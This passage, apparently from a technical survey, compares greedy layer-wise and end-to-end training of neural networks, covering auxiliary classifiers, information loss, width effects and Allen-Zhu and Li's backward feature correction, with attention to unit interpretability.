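The top-layer units were clearly more selective than any in the first layer. When the researchers retrained without images containing faces, the best face unit reached only 72.5%, so the original unit had learned from faces and did not just happen to respond to round shapes. The test images that activated the original unit most strongly were faces, and activation maximisation also produced a picture of a face.

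These detectors are still modest, since the best face unit was wrong on about 6,800 of the 37,000 images even though the researchers had chosen it and its threshold using the same images. More importantly for interpretability, the table reports only one unit per category. Lee and colleagues averaged over the features in a layer, so their scores give some idea of how a typical unit behaves. The YouTube experiment does not show whether the other top-layer units responded to anything a person could name.

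Depth did not have this effect in every kind of network, either. When the researchers trained ordinary deep autoencoders on the same task, the best face unit scored 72.3% with three layers and 70.9% with six.

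## Greedy training compared with end-to-end training

Most early studies fine-tuned their greedy stacks end to end before measuring accuracy, so their results show little about what greedy training can achieve alone. In 2006, Bengio and colleagues found that networks with supervised stages, trained with labels, did worse than those with unsupervised stages, even after fine-tuning. Belilovsky and colleagues tried supervised stages again in 2018, with convolutional layers and ImageNet. They never fine-tuned the whole network, so their accuracy figures reflect greedy training alone.

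They chose ImageNet because alternatives to backpropagation that work on small images often fail there. Feedback alignment, for example, sends errors down through fixed random weights. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63%, compared with 68% for backpropagation, but on ImageNet it reached only 6.6%, compared with 50.9% for backpropagation.

### The auxiliary classifier

Each stage is a single convolutional layer with a temporary classifier on top, known as an auxiliary classifier. The simplest version computes

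z = LAx,

where x is the stage's output, A averages each channel over the four quarters of the image, and L computes a weighted sum of these averages for each class. The averaging keeps the classifier small. The first ImageNet stage produces 256 channels of 112 by 112 positions, or 3.2 million numbers per image. A linear classifier for 1,000 classes would need 3.2 billion weights to use them all, but it needs only about a million to use four averages per channel.

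The stage and this linear classifier together form a network with one hidden layer. Belilovsky and colleagues also tried auxiliary classifiers with one or two convolutional layers, for a total of two or three hidden layers. The last auxiliary classifier is kept and produces the finished network's output.

A deeper auxiliary classifier makes a stage less greedy. Suppose a stage can pass on only two of three on-off features, P, Q and R. The label is 1 when exactly one of P and Q is on, all four combinations of P and Q are equally common, and R matches the label 80% of the time. A linear classifier given P and Q can get at most three of the four combinations right, for 75% accuracy, so a stage with a linear auxiliary classifier does better if it keeps R and drops P or Q. A classifier with a hidden layer can get every case right from P and Q, so the stage does best by keeping both.

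### Accuracy against AlexNet and VGG

AlexNet is Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's network, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and VGG is a family of deeper networks from 2014. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's top prediction is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its top five.

| Network | Training | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
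| Eight stages, one hidden layer per training problem | Greedy | 58.1% | 79.7% |
| Eight stages, two hidden layers | Greedy | 65.7% | 86.3% |
| Eight stages, three hidden layers | Greedy | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| VGG-11, three hidden layers | Greedy | 67.6% | 88.0% |
| VGG-11 | End-to-end | 67.9% | 88.0% |
| AlexNet | End-to-end | 56.5% | 79.1% |
| VGG-13 | End-to-end | 69.9% | 89.3% |
| VGG-19 | End-to-end | 72.9% | 90.9% |
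| ResNet-152 | End-to-end | 78.3% | 94.1% |

With linear auxiliary classifiers, the greedily trained network slightly outperformed AlexNet, but it was larger. Deeper auxiliary classifiers raised top-1 accuracy by more than 11 points. Network size does not explain this gain, since a version with a smaller final classifier reached 88.5% top-5 accuracy with only 46 million weights, compared with 138 million for VGG-16.

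The two VGG-11 rows are the cleanest comparison because the finished networks have the same architecture. Their results differ by at most 0.3 points. Greedy training did not take fewer passes through the data, since it repeats the training schedule for each stage, but it can save memory. On CIFAR-10, a five-stage network trained greedily with linear auxiliary classifiers reached 88.3% accuracy. The same network trained end to end reached 89.7% and used five times as much memory.

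The best networks trained end to end still performed much better. ResNet-152 has 152 layers and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Belilovsky and colleagues expected greedy training to extend to such networks but did not test this.

### Linear separability rises with each layer

The linear separability of a layer is the highest accuracy a linear classifier can reach from its output. In the ImageNet network with linear auxiliary classifiers, top-5 accuracy rose from about 23% after the first stage to about 80% after the eighth. It rose almost evenly over the first five stages, and the last two added less than a percentage point.

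Belilovsky and colleagues studied this more closely by fitting linear probes to every layer of five-stage networks on CIFAR-10. Linear separability rose with depth when the auxiliary classifiers were linear, as expected, since that objective directly rewards it. It also rose when the auxiliary classifiers were deeper, although their objective does not require it. With linear auxiliary classifiers, separability rose fastest in the early layers and then levelled off, while with deeper ones it rose more slowly and ended higher.

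The ImageNet network's features were also useful for other images. A linear classifier on Caltech-101, trained on 30 images per category, scored 45.5% using the network's first layer, 70.0% using the third and 82.6% using the eighth. The best unsupervised stack of Zeiler and colleagues had scored 71.0% with the same number of labelled images, but it was trained on about 3,000 unlabelled photographs, while the ImageNet network was trained on 1.2 million labelled ones.

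Separability and accuracy don't measure whether a person can interpret a layer. The last stage of the ImageNet network with linear auxiliary classifiers has 4,096 channels. Its classifier receives 16,384 averages, four per channel, and computes each class's score from all of them. The training objective depends only on those scores, not on whether any single channel responds to something a person could name. Belilovsky and colleagues did not examine what the units in their stages respond to.

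Shrinking each layer during greedy training could reduce the number of units a person has to inspect. One experiment cut each new layer from 128 channels to 64 before training the next. The finished network scored 87.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.5% for a network of the same final size trained end to end. It is unknown whether the remaining channels are any easier to interpret than the removed ones.

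### How a local objective discards information

In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) investigated why networks trained in supervised stages often perform worse than those trained end to end. They divided a 32-layer residual network into 2, 4, 8 or 16 stages and gave each stage its own objective. In most of their experiments they trained the stages simultaneously, so the comparison is more about the effect of local objectives than the effect of freezing earlier stages.

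The table gives test error on CIFAR-10. The first column of results is for linear auxiliary classifiers, and the second is for deeper ones with a convolutional layer and two fully connected layers. The third adds the researchers' remedy, a requirement to reconstruct the image.

| Stages | Linear auxiliary classifier | Deeper auxiliary classifier | Deeper, with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.30% | 8.69% | 8.13% |
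| 4 | 16.07% | 11.48% | 8.64% |
| 8 | 21.19% | 14.17% | 11.40% |
| 16 | 24.59% | 16.21% | 14.23% |

End-to-end training had an error of 7.37%, so dividing the network into 16 stages with linear auxiliary classifiers more than tripled it.

In linear probe tests, classes were much more separable in the first stages of the greedy networks than in the same layers of the end-to-end network. The later greedy stages added little, though, while the end-to-end network improved steadily with depth and overtook them.

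Wang and colleagues therefore estimated how much information each layer's output h retained about the image x and the label y. For the image, they trained a decoder to rebuild x from h. For the label, they trained a new 32-layer network on h and recorded its test accuracy. This network is a much stronger probe than a linear one, so it can also find information that a linear probe would miss.

In the end-to-end network, information about the image fell gradually from layer to layer, while information about the label stayed constant. In the greedy networks, both fell sharply in the first few stages. This is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' 2006 suggestion, which they did not measure, that an early stage keeps only the information its own small classifier can use.

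Test accuracy is an imperfect estimate of mutual information because a new network might fail to find information that a layer still contains. But the researchers used the same procedure on every layer of both kinds of network, so this is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

Wang and colleagues also built a data set in which they knew what each task required. Each image was an MNIST digit placed at one of 64 positions on a photograph, and a network learned to name the digit, its position or the background. End-to-end networks kept the information about their own task through all the layers, while networks with four greedy stages usually lost some of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that end-to-end training protects useful information by letting early layers also keep a lot of irrelevant information. The irrelevant information makes the early layers worse at classifying on their own,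 which a greedy objective penalises.

Their remedy gives each stage except the last the objective

λ₁R(x|h) + λ₂CE,

where R(x|h) is the error in reconstructing the original image from the stage's output, CE is the cross-entropy of the auxiliary classifier, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Like the stacks of Zeiler and colleagues, these stages reconstruct the image itself instead of the layer below. The earliest stages did best with a small λ₂, which favours passing information on over classifying immediately.

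With 16 stages, a deeper auxiliary classifier removed about half of the excess error, and reconstruction removed some more. Replacing cross-entropy with an objective that rewards similar outputs for images of the same class lowered the error to 12.75%, still 5 points above end-to-end training. With only two stages, the gap nearly disappeared. On ImageNet, a 101-layer network divided into two stages had a top-1 error of 21.85%, compared with 22.03% end to end, and needed 39% less memory. But each stage is dozens of layers deep, so this is far from training one layer at a time.

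In one test, Wang and colleagues froze each stage after training it, then trained the next stage on its stored outputs. With a 110-layer network split into four stages, the error on CIFAR-10 was 8.39%, compared with 7.30% when the stages were trained simultaneously and 6.50% with end-to-end training. They suggest that the changing outputs of unfinished stages act as a regulariser, which is missing when the stages are frozen.

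A decoder can rebuild the image even when its details are spread across all the channels, so retaining more information does not make a stage easier to interpret.

### Removing information on purpose

Lyu, Wu and Du (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, took nearly the opposite approach. They measured how layers change during end-to-end training and found that lower layers settle first. They also found that the information in a layer's output first grows and then shrinks. They concluded that a local objective should reward discarding information that does not help predict the label. Each of their stages minimises

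CE + βH(h),

where H(h) is the entropy of the stage's output, a measure of how much the output varies, and β is small.

The estimate of H(h) is an entropy computed from the similarities between the outputs for every pair of images in a batch. It is 0 if all the images give the same output, and log₂ 128 = 7 bits if 128 images all give completely different outputs. The penalty therefore favours giving similar outputs to images that the classifier does not need to tell apart.

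On CIFAR-10, a five-layer network trained this way scored 84.66%, compared with 83.27% for greedy training without the penalty and 84.63% for end-to-end training. Larger networks scored lower than they did with end-to-end training. An 18-layer residual network scored 91.73% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.02% end to end, and 72.03% compared with 75.61% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Lyu and colleagues think the gap may arise because the information available for classification stops growing in the middle layers.

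The practical test was recognising traffic signs in two data sets. The Chinese set has 6,164 images in 58 categories, and the German set has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images in 43 categories.

| Training | Chinese signs | German signs |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 98.23% | 97.38% |
| Greedy, no entropy penalty | 98.62% | 97.32% |
| Greedy, with entropy penalty | 98.73% | 97.88% |

For the Chinese signs, the network also drew a box around each sign, and the boxes from greedy training with the penalty were more accurate. But these are small tests of an easy task. The signs fill about a fifth of each image on average. The Chinese test set has about 1,230 images, so the half-point advantage is about six signs, compared with about 63 for the German signs. Lyu and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs, and the result on CIFAR-100 suggests that the advantage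 would not carry over to harder tasks.

Lyu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who improved greedy training by making stages keep more information. Both may be right, because Lyu and colleagues used a very weak penalty (β = 0.006 for the five-layer network), which may have discouraged overfitting without removing much information that later stages needed. Neither group compared the two objectives on the same network.

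### Making the layers wider

A wider layer has more room for details that its own objective does not need. Mansur and Zylberberg tested whether width could make up for training each layer without information from the layers above. They trained one convolutional layer at a time, whereas earlier successes with unlabelled images, such as Greedy InfoMax, had used stages of several layers.

They used the Barlow Twins objective, which compares a layer's outputs for two altered copies of each image. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) traces its central idea to the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed in 1961 that the brain organises sensory messages by reducing redundancy. A small temporary network, called the projector, first turns the layer's output for each copy into 256 numbers. *On the Optimal Representation Efficiency of Barlow Twins* (2025) gives the correlation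 between output i for the first copies and output j for the second copies. In slightly different notation, it is

Cᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢa′ⱼ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ a′ⱼ²).

Here aᵢ is output i for the first copy of an image and a′ⱼ is output j for the second copy, both measured from their averages over the batch. The sums run over the images in the batch. The objective to minimise is

Σᵢ(1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ².

The first part rewards matching outputs for the two copies, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises outputs that duplicate each other. Mansur and Zylberberg set λ to 0.1632. Suppose the projector has only two outputs and each correlates at 0.9 with itself across the copies. The first part is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. The second part adds 0.1632 × 2 × 0.81 ≈ 0.26 if the two outputs duplicate each other, so that every correlation is 0.9, and nothing if they are uncorrelated.

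The penalty applies to the projector's outputs, which the researchers discard after training, so the layer's own channels can still duplicate one another. Interpretability would benefit if each unit represented something different, but the penalty doesn't ensure this.

The basic four-layer network has 32, 64, 128 and 256 channels. The researchers multiplied these numbers by factors from 0.25 to 32. The widest network has 8,192 channels in its last layer and about 396 million convolutional weights, roughly a thousand times as many as the basic network. The researchers also trained an eight-layer network, with two layers at each of the four channel counts, at up to 16 times the basic width.

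Both kinds of training again had 1,000 passes in total. Greedy training divided these among the layers, so each layer of the eight-layer network trained for only 125 passes, while end-to-end training trained every layer for all 1,000. The researchers chose the step size, the projector and λ for good end-to-end results and used the same settings for greedy training. This favours end-to-end training, but they tuned the settings only at 1× and 8× width.

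### The reversal at 32× width

Widening the four-layer network from 1× to 32× raised its final accuracy, averaged over three runs, by 14.76 points with greedy training and 7.97 points with end-to-end training. The table shows one set of runs. Its last column comes from an additional end-to-end test in which the step size shrank gradually to zero.

| Width | Greedy | End-to-end | End-to-end, shrinking step size |
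|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 50.40% | 55.37% | 55.52% |
| 1× | 63.60% | 67.69% | 66.58% |
| 4× | 71.98% | 75.85% | 75.43% |
| 8× | 75.37% | 77.32% | 77.88% |
| 16× | 77.03% | 77.83% | 77.88% |
| 32× | 78.29% | 75.39% | 77.08% |

Greedy training was 4 points behind end-to-end training at 1× width and less than 1 point behind at 16×. At 32× it was ahead in all three runs.

Part of this reversal comes from end-to-end training getting worse. In the 32× run shown here, end-to-end accuracy peaked at 77.43% after 260 passes and then fell by 2 points. Greedy accuracy peaked at 78.29% after 920 passes and stayed near that level. Comparing the peaks reduces the greedy lead from 2.90 points to 0.86. Shrinking the step size also recovered much of the loss in final accuracy. End-to-end training's highest final accuracy at any width in the table was 77.88%, 0.41 points below the best greedy network.

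The peak after 260 passes is close to the 250 passes each greedy layer had, so freezing may have helped partly by stopping each layer before long training made it worse. Mansur and Zylberberg suggest that freezing preserves distinctions between classes that further training without labels can erode. They did not test this, for example by freezing the layers of an end-to-end network partway through training.

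The eight-layer result is weaker. Widening the network from 1× to 16× raised final accuracy by 12.01 points with greedy training and by only 0.07 points with end-to-end training, which left the two almost equal. But the end-to-end network's accuracy had peaked earlier in training and then declined, and that peak was still higher than the greedy network's. The researchers could not train a wider version to see whether the order would reverse.

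Greedy training also led at the greatest widths when the four-layer experiment was repeated on CIFAR-100. When the experiment was repeated with SimCLR, an objective that rewards a network for matching two copies of an image and telling them apart from other images, end-to-end training kept a small lead at 32× width, 76.24% to 75.92%. Greater width therefore seems to shrink end-to-end training's lead more generally than it puts greedy training ahead. All these networks are small by current standards, and none has skip connections.

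### Two measures of how classes are arranged

At 32× width, the greedy network had higher accuracy but a worse Barlow Twins score than the end-to-end network. The objective rewards matching two copies of an image, which does not always make classes easier to tell apart. Mansur and Zylberberg therefore looked at how each network arranged the ten classes in its last layer.

They used two measures, signal-signal factorisation and signal-noise factorisation, from *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2024). That paper derives a formula that gives the error of a simple linear classifier in terms of four properties of a layer's output. As the number of labelled examples grows, the other two properties stop affecting the error, and these two determine the error that remains.

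Both measures start from the average output for each class. The averages for ten classes differ along at most nine independent directions. Let vᵢ be the variance of the class averages along direction i, nᵢ the variance among images of the same class along that direction, and d the number of directions. With the classes coded as Mansur and Zylberberg code them, the formulas reduce to

signal-signal factorisation = (Σvᵢ)² / (d Σvᵢ²),

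signal-noise factorisation = (Σvᵢ)² / (d Σvᵢnᵢ).

With three classes, the class averages can differ along two directions. If their variance is 4 along one and 1 along the other, signal-signal factorisation is (4 + 1)²/(2 × (4² + 1²)) ≈ 0.74. If the variance is 2.5 along each, signal-signal factorisation is 1, the highest possible value. The measure is high when the differences between classes are spread evenly over the available directions.

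Signal-noise factorisation compares those differences with the variation inside each class. Suppose the class averages have variances of 4 and 1 along two directions, and images of the same class have a variance of 1 along each. The factorisation is then 5²/(2 × 5) = 2.5. Halving the variation inside the classes doubles it to 5. Variation inside the classes along any other direction has no effect.

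In the end-to-end networks, signal-signal factorisation rose up to 4× width and then fell. In the greedy networks it kept rising and overtook the end-to-end value at around 8×. Signal-noise factorisation was higher in the end-to-end networks up to 8× and higher in the greedy networks at 16× and 32×. At 32×, the finished greedy network exceeded the highest values the end-to-end network reached at any point in training, so the decline late in end-to-end training cannot fully explain the greedy advantage in arrangement.

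The arrangement of classes is therefore a plausible explanation for the accuracy results, but it doesn't match them closely. Greedy accuracy overtook end-to-end accuracy only at 32×, well after signal-signal factorisation had crossed over. The theory also concerns a linear classifier, whereas Mansur and Zylberberg measured accuracy by a vote among the 200 most similar training images. That vote depends on similarity across the whole output, including directions that the two measures ignore.

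Wakhloo and colleagues describe outputs with high signal-signal factorisation as disentangled, because different variables lie along separate directions. But each direction can mix all the channels, so a disentangled layer is not necessarily readable. With ten classes, the differences between class averages fit into nine directions in any layer, however the network was trained, so this does not matter for the concentration test.

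## Lower-layer errors that later layers cannot correct

Wang and colleagues found that a supervised stage can discard information that later stages need. A stage can also learn a slightly wrong feature because it tries to fit part of the target that only a higher layer can represent properly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that these errors in learned features are the fundamental reason greedy training does worse than end-to-end training. When all the layers train together, the upper layers help to correct the lower ones, which cannot happen once the lower layers are frozen.

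### Learning upwards and correcting downwards

The argument builds on Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, which studies targets of the form

F(x) + αG(F(x)).

F is a simple function that accounts for most of the target. G is a more complicated function of F's output, and the small number α limits how much G adds to the target. As an analogy, they suggest that F could stand for the 85% of CIFAR-10 images that simpler methods classify correctly, and G for a further 11% that need a deep network.

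In forward feature learning, a network learns F in its first hidden layer and uses the result to learn G in its second. This can greatly reduce the number of training examples needed. In one case, F consists of two weighted sums of d inputs and G is a polynomial of degree 10. Earlier analyses required about d¹⁰ examples to learn the combined function well, while learning it in two steps takes a number roughly proportional to d.

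Greedy training, like forward feature learning, learns from the bottom layer up, but it trains the layers one at a time instead of together. The first layer cannot represent G(F(x)), so fitting it to the whole target leaves an error of about α in its version of F. Freezing the layer at that point gives the second layer only F(x) ± α, and Allen-Zhu and Li warn that the error may then be very hard or even impossible to remove.

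The 2020 paper shows that joint training reduces the first layer's error for a particular class of networks, a result their 2019 analysis did not establish. It introduces the term "backward feature correction" for how lower-layer features improve when higher layers train with them.

### How an unwanted term gets in

Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate the problem with a network whose units square their total input instead of computing max(0, x). A fixed first step supplies x₁², x₂² and x₃². The first trained stage squares weighted sums of these, so it can produce polynomials of degree 4 at most. The second trained stage can reach degree 8. The target is

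x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

Ideally, the first stage would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and the second would combine that result with x₃² to produce the rest. The first stage would then have no use for x₃. But if it trains alone, its objective is to fit the whole target as well as it can. Setting x₂ to zero makes the effect easier to see, because the target then expands to

x₁⁴ + 0.1x₁⁸ + 0.2x₁⁴x₃² + 0.1x₃⁴.

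1. The term x₁⁴ has degree 4, and a unit that squares x₁² fits it exactly.
2. The term 0.1x₃⁴ comes from the complicated part of the target, but it also has degree 4. The first stage can therefore reduce its error by fitting it.
3. The term 0.2x₁⁴x₃² has degree 6, which is out of reach. It is large when x₁² and x₃² are both large, so the first stage can imitate it to some extent with a multiple of x₁²x₃².
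4. One unit can provide all of this by adding √0.1·x₃² to x₁² before squaring: (x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² ≈ x₁⁴ + 0.63x₁²x₃² + 0.1x₃⁴.

The unit also can't represent the remaining term, 0.1x₁⁸, but that term doesn't involve x₃. How much x₃² the unit picks up depends on the input distribution, and Allen-Zhu and Li offer this unit only as one possible outcome. Their general point is that the best degree-4 fit is usually not x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, even when the inputs follow a normal distribution.

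Once the first stage is frozen, the second stage has to work with the mixture. It can recover x₁⁴ only by subtracting 0.63x₁²x₃² and 0.1x₃⁴, and it can do that only if other units happen to supply those terms.

### How training the upper layer removes it

If both stages train together, the second stage fits most of the complicated part. The first stage then only has to fit what is left, which is close to x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴. Including x₃² in the first stage's feature now increases the error, so gradient descent reduces the weight on x₃².

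In a simplified version of another of their examples, the target is x₁⁴ + α(x₁⁴ + x₃)² with α = 0.01. Suppose that the first stage, training alone, has learned (x₁² + 0.01x₃²)². For an input with x₁ = x₃ = 1, the complicated part of the target, which misled the first stage, is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04.

The second stage now trains on the imperfect feature, whose value for this input is 1.01² ≈ 1.0201. The stage contributes 0.01 × 2.0201² ≈ 0.0408, which is 0.0008 away from the correct value. Subtracting that contribution from the full target of 1.04 leaves 0.9992 for the first stage to fit, while the ideal feature x₁⁴ would give 1. The misleading signal is now about 50 times smaller. By Allen-Zhu and Li's reasoning, the unwanted weight on x₃² can fall from about α to about α² (from 0.01 to 0.0001). The cleaner feature lets the second stage fit its part more accurately, which reduces the unwanted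 weight again.

The process works because the second stage's contribution is multiplied by α, so an error of size α in the lower feature causes an error of only about α² in that contribution. Ordinary gradient descent on all the layers makes both kinds of change together, so there is no need to alternate between the two stages.

### Labels on frozen units

Allen-Zhu and Li's example suggests a problem for anyone who labels a frozen stage, though they do not discuss how people describe units. Someone who inspects the unit (x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² might reasonably label it "x₁²", because x₁² has by far the larger weight. Under that label, the unit should not respond when x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 2. But its response is 1.6, which is stronger than its response of 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0.

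Activation maximisation would not reveal the mistake. Among inputs of norm 2, setting x₁ = 2 gives the unit a total input of 4 before squaring, and setting x₃ = 2 gives it 1.26. The search would therefore end at an input where x₃ = 0, which would appear to confirm the label.

The error would carry over to units above this feature. According to the labels, a second-stage unit that adds x₃² to the feature computes x₁⁴ + x₃² before squaring. It actually computes x₁⁴ + 0.63x₁²x₃² + 0.1x₃⁴ + x₃². The unit's description would be wrong even though the person had read the unit's weights correctly.

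In principle, this mislabelling can be avoided by testing the unit on inputs where x₁ is small and x₃ is large, which would reveal the second term. The corrected label would then stay correct as long as the stage remained frozen. But a feature that mixes two things needs a longer description, and the descriptions may grow longer with each later stage built on such features.

### What the theorem assumes

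Allen-Zhu and Li prove that backward feature correction works for a class of target functions that are themselves layered networks. The main assumptions are these:

- Every unit squares its total input, so level ℓ of the target is a polynomial of degree 2^ℓ.
- Above the lowest levels, each level takes input from the level directly below and, through a skip link, from at least one earlier level.
- Level ℓ contributes to the target with weight αℓ, and each weight is much smaller than the one before. This is the information gap.
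- The levels become narrower with depth, their weights are neither very large nor very small, and the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or certain mixtures of Gaussians.

Under these conditions, a variant of gradient descent finds a network with any desired error ε with probability at least 0.99. The number of examples and the running time grow only as a power of d/ε, where d is the number of inputs. But the number of levels must grow more slowly than log log d, which is about 2.6 when d is a million, so the theorem does not cover the much deeper networks in the paper's experiments.

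A second theorem describes the correction itself. When the first ℓ levels of the network fit the target with error ε, the squared error in the features at a lower level k is at most about

(α²ℓ₊₁ + ε²)/α²ₖ.

Suppose the second, third and fourth levels have weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. If training stops at the second level, the squared error in that level's features can be about 0.1² = 0.01. Adding the third level reduces this to about 0.01² = 0.0001, if the overall error falls to match.

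The information gap looks plausible for image classification. A network with two hidden layers can correctly classify more than 75% of CIFAR-10 images, and in Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, going from depth 7 to depth 8 raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. The gap ensures that a lower layer starts out nearly right and needs only a small correction. Allen-Zhu and Li cite earlier experiments in which deep networks failed to learn layered targets without this gap.

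Even a perfect correction would not make individual units readable, because the theorem recovers each level's features only up to a rotation. For example, a layer that should represent x₁⁴ and x₂⁴ might instead have two units that compute (x₁² + 2x₂²)²/5 and (2x₁² − x₂²)²/5. Both pairs have the same sum, but each unit in the second pair mixes the two inputs. The theory also uses a wide layer whose units compute many random mixtures of x₁² and x₂². This gives the next layer enough to learn from, but leaves few units, if any, that a person could name.

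Low error doesn't guarantee the right features. Allen-Zhu and Li note that networks with very different lower layers might fit the target equally well. Their proof depends on the gradual path of gradient descent, in which the algorithm adds one layer at a time and keeps training those below.

They prove that methods with fixed features, such as kernel methods, need a number of examples that grows faster than any power of d to learn these targets. They do not prove that greedy training must fail. They argue that uncorrected errors make it unlikely to succeed, and they say they know of no simple layer-wise algorithm that can learn these targets. The case against greedy training therefore rests on this argument and on experiments.

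### Experiments on AlexNet, VGG-19 and WideResNet

In the AlexNet experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li examined the features directly. They trained only the first of the network's five convolutional layers for 80 passes through the data, leaving the other four frozen at their random starting weights, and then trained all five for another 120 passes. During the first 80 passes, the first layer's filters developed some recognisable structure and then stopped changing much. They improved again once the upper layers began to train.

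This is evidence that upper layers can improve a first layer, although the researchers judged the filters by eye. They had also changed AlexNet so that its output drew on all five layers, which meant the first layer initially had to learn alongside four layers of random weights. Some of its poor early features may reflect those random layers rather than a tendency to fit overly complex signals.

The accuracy experiments used a more standard greedy procedure. For VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers, each stage was one convolutional layer with a temporary linear classifier on its averaged output. For WideResNet-34, most stages were blocks of two convolutional layers. Each stage trained for 120 passes over the data while everything below it stayed frozen. The comparison networks grew in the same way, but their lower layers continued to train, so the two procedures differed in little except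 the freezing.

The greedy networks already performed worse than the comparison networks at the second hidden layer. In moderately wide greedy networks, such as those with 64 channels, test accuracy stopped improving after about three layers. The comparison networks performed almost the same as networks trained together from random weights, so adding layers one at a time did not by itself hurt performance.

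Allen-Zhu and Li also tested how many layers need correction, using CIFAR-100 and a 34-layer residual network five times the usual width. They trained a group of bottom layers together, froze them, and then trained all the layers above. The table gives test accuracy for single networks.

| Layers in the bottom group | Bottom group alone | Group frozen, rest trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
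| 1 | 16.0% | 79.4% | 79.7% |
| 3 | 41.1% | 72.9% | 79.9% |
| 5 | 58.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| 9 | 67.3% | 69.8% | 79.3% |
| 13 | 72.0% | 72.1% | 79.4% |
| 21 | 76.9% | 76.1% | 79.1% |

Freezing the first layer barely reduced performance, even though that layer reached only 16% by itself. Freezing three layers reduced it by 7 points. With 13 layers frozen, the rest of the network added just 0.1 points to what the frozen layers achieved by themselves. So in this network, most of the loss came from freezing layers above the first.

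The upper layers' influence is clearest in comparisons with the same number of frozen layers. With five layers frozen, accuracy was 72.7% if those five had trained by themselves and 78.3% if they had first trained together with the next eight. Training with the upper layers thus made those five more useful, even after they were frozen.

These results fit the theory, but they don't show that contaminated features were the cause. Wang and colleagues' explanation, that early layers discard information, predicts a similar pattern. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether a layer has mixed x₃² into its features or lost x₃ altogether.

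Allen-Zhu and Li describe the corrections as small because the lower layers' weights before and after correction had average correlations of 0.93 to 0.97. However, when they trained all the layers for this comparison, they added a penalty that kept the lower weights close to their earlier values. The correlations therefore show that a good solution exists near the uncorrected one, but they don't show that ordinary training would stay as close.

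They also visualised units before and after correction using activation maximisation. With an ordinarily trained network, this produced what looked like fine-grained noise, so they switched to adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. In the resulting pictures, correction changed the features visibly but locally. Nobody tested whether people could describe the corrected units more accurately.

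### Stronger classifiers and wider layers

The temporary classifiers in these experiments were linear. Allen-Zhu and Li do not count training with deep auxiliary classifiers as layer-wise, because the auxiliary layers take part in hierarchical learning. By that definition, the greedy VGG-11 of Belilovsky and colleagues, which came within 0.3 points of end-to-end training on ImageNet, isn't a counterexample.

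The theory may explain why deeper auxiliary classifiers help. A classifier with its own hidden layers can fit some of the complicated part of the target, which lets the stage drop the unwanted terms before it freezes. But the temporary layers limit how good this correction can be. In the 34-layer network, the best accuracy required correction across at least eight layers, many more than the one or two in Belilovsky and colleagues' auxiliary classifiers.

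It is less clear whether wider layers would prevent these errors. In Allen-Zhu and Li's toy example, adding units does not remove the unwanted term, because the extra units are new combinations of the same contaminated features. If every unit contains x₁² and x₃² in the same proportion, no weighted sum of the units can separate them. A wider layer would help if its units contained the two in different proportions, which the argument does not rule out for real networks. Their claim that greedy accuracy stops improving after three layers also applies only to moderately wide networks. Mansur and Zylberberg's much wider stages rivaled end-to-end training, but those stages learned without labels, so the result does not show how width affects supervised stages.

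### Stages trained without labels

An unsupervised stage never sees the labels, so it cannot overfit to their complicated part, but it can make a similar mistake with its own objective. A restricted Boltzmann machine at the bottom of a stack has to model the images as if no other layer would follow, so its weights may capture structure that an upper layer could model better.

The optimistic objective in *Layer-wise training of deep generative models* avoids this in principle. It scores the bottom layer by

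max over Q of the average of log Σₕ P(x|h)Q(h),

where P(x|h) is the probability that the layer gives to image x for hidden pattern h, Q can be any distribution over hidden patterns, and the average runs over the training images. This amounts to assuming that the upper layers will later produce the best possible distribution.

If the upper layers can reproduce that distribution exactly, the bottom layer is part of the best whole model, even though it was trained first and then left unchanged. If they cannot, the finished model's average log probability is below the best possible by at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and the one they produce.

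This shows that freezing a layer does not have to make its errors permanent, provided its objective properly accounts for what the later layers can do. The guarantee requires finding the exact optimum and representing any distribution over hidden patterns, neither of which is realistic for a large layer. It can also be trivial, because if the hidden layer is as wide as the image, the bottom layer can copy its input and leave all the modelling to the layers above.

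### Features that a lower layer can miss entirely

More recent theory asks which features a supervised stage can find before the upper layers have learned anything. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, analyse a simplified form of greedy training that they call Neural LoFi. Each layer looks for features φ of its input that maximise

|average of y·φ(x)²|,

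where y is the label and φ must be simple in terms of the layer below. If y is 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, a feature scores highly when its squared value is on average much larger for one class than the other. The method also keeps the feature with the strongest direct correlation with the label. It then combines the selected features at random into a new, wider layer, where the next search begins.

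According to this theory, greedy stages work well when each step of the task produces a simple correlation with the label that the next layer can detect. A pattern that is complicated in the pixels may be simple in the second layer's outputs. But with too few training images, noise can hide even a real correlation.

The theory gives little reason to expect interpretable units. Dandi and colleagues note that the weight directions a layer selects are not directly interpretable because they depend on the random weights in the layers below. The random mixing then spreads each selected feature over many units.

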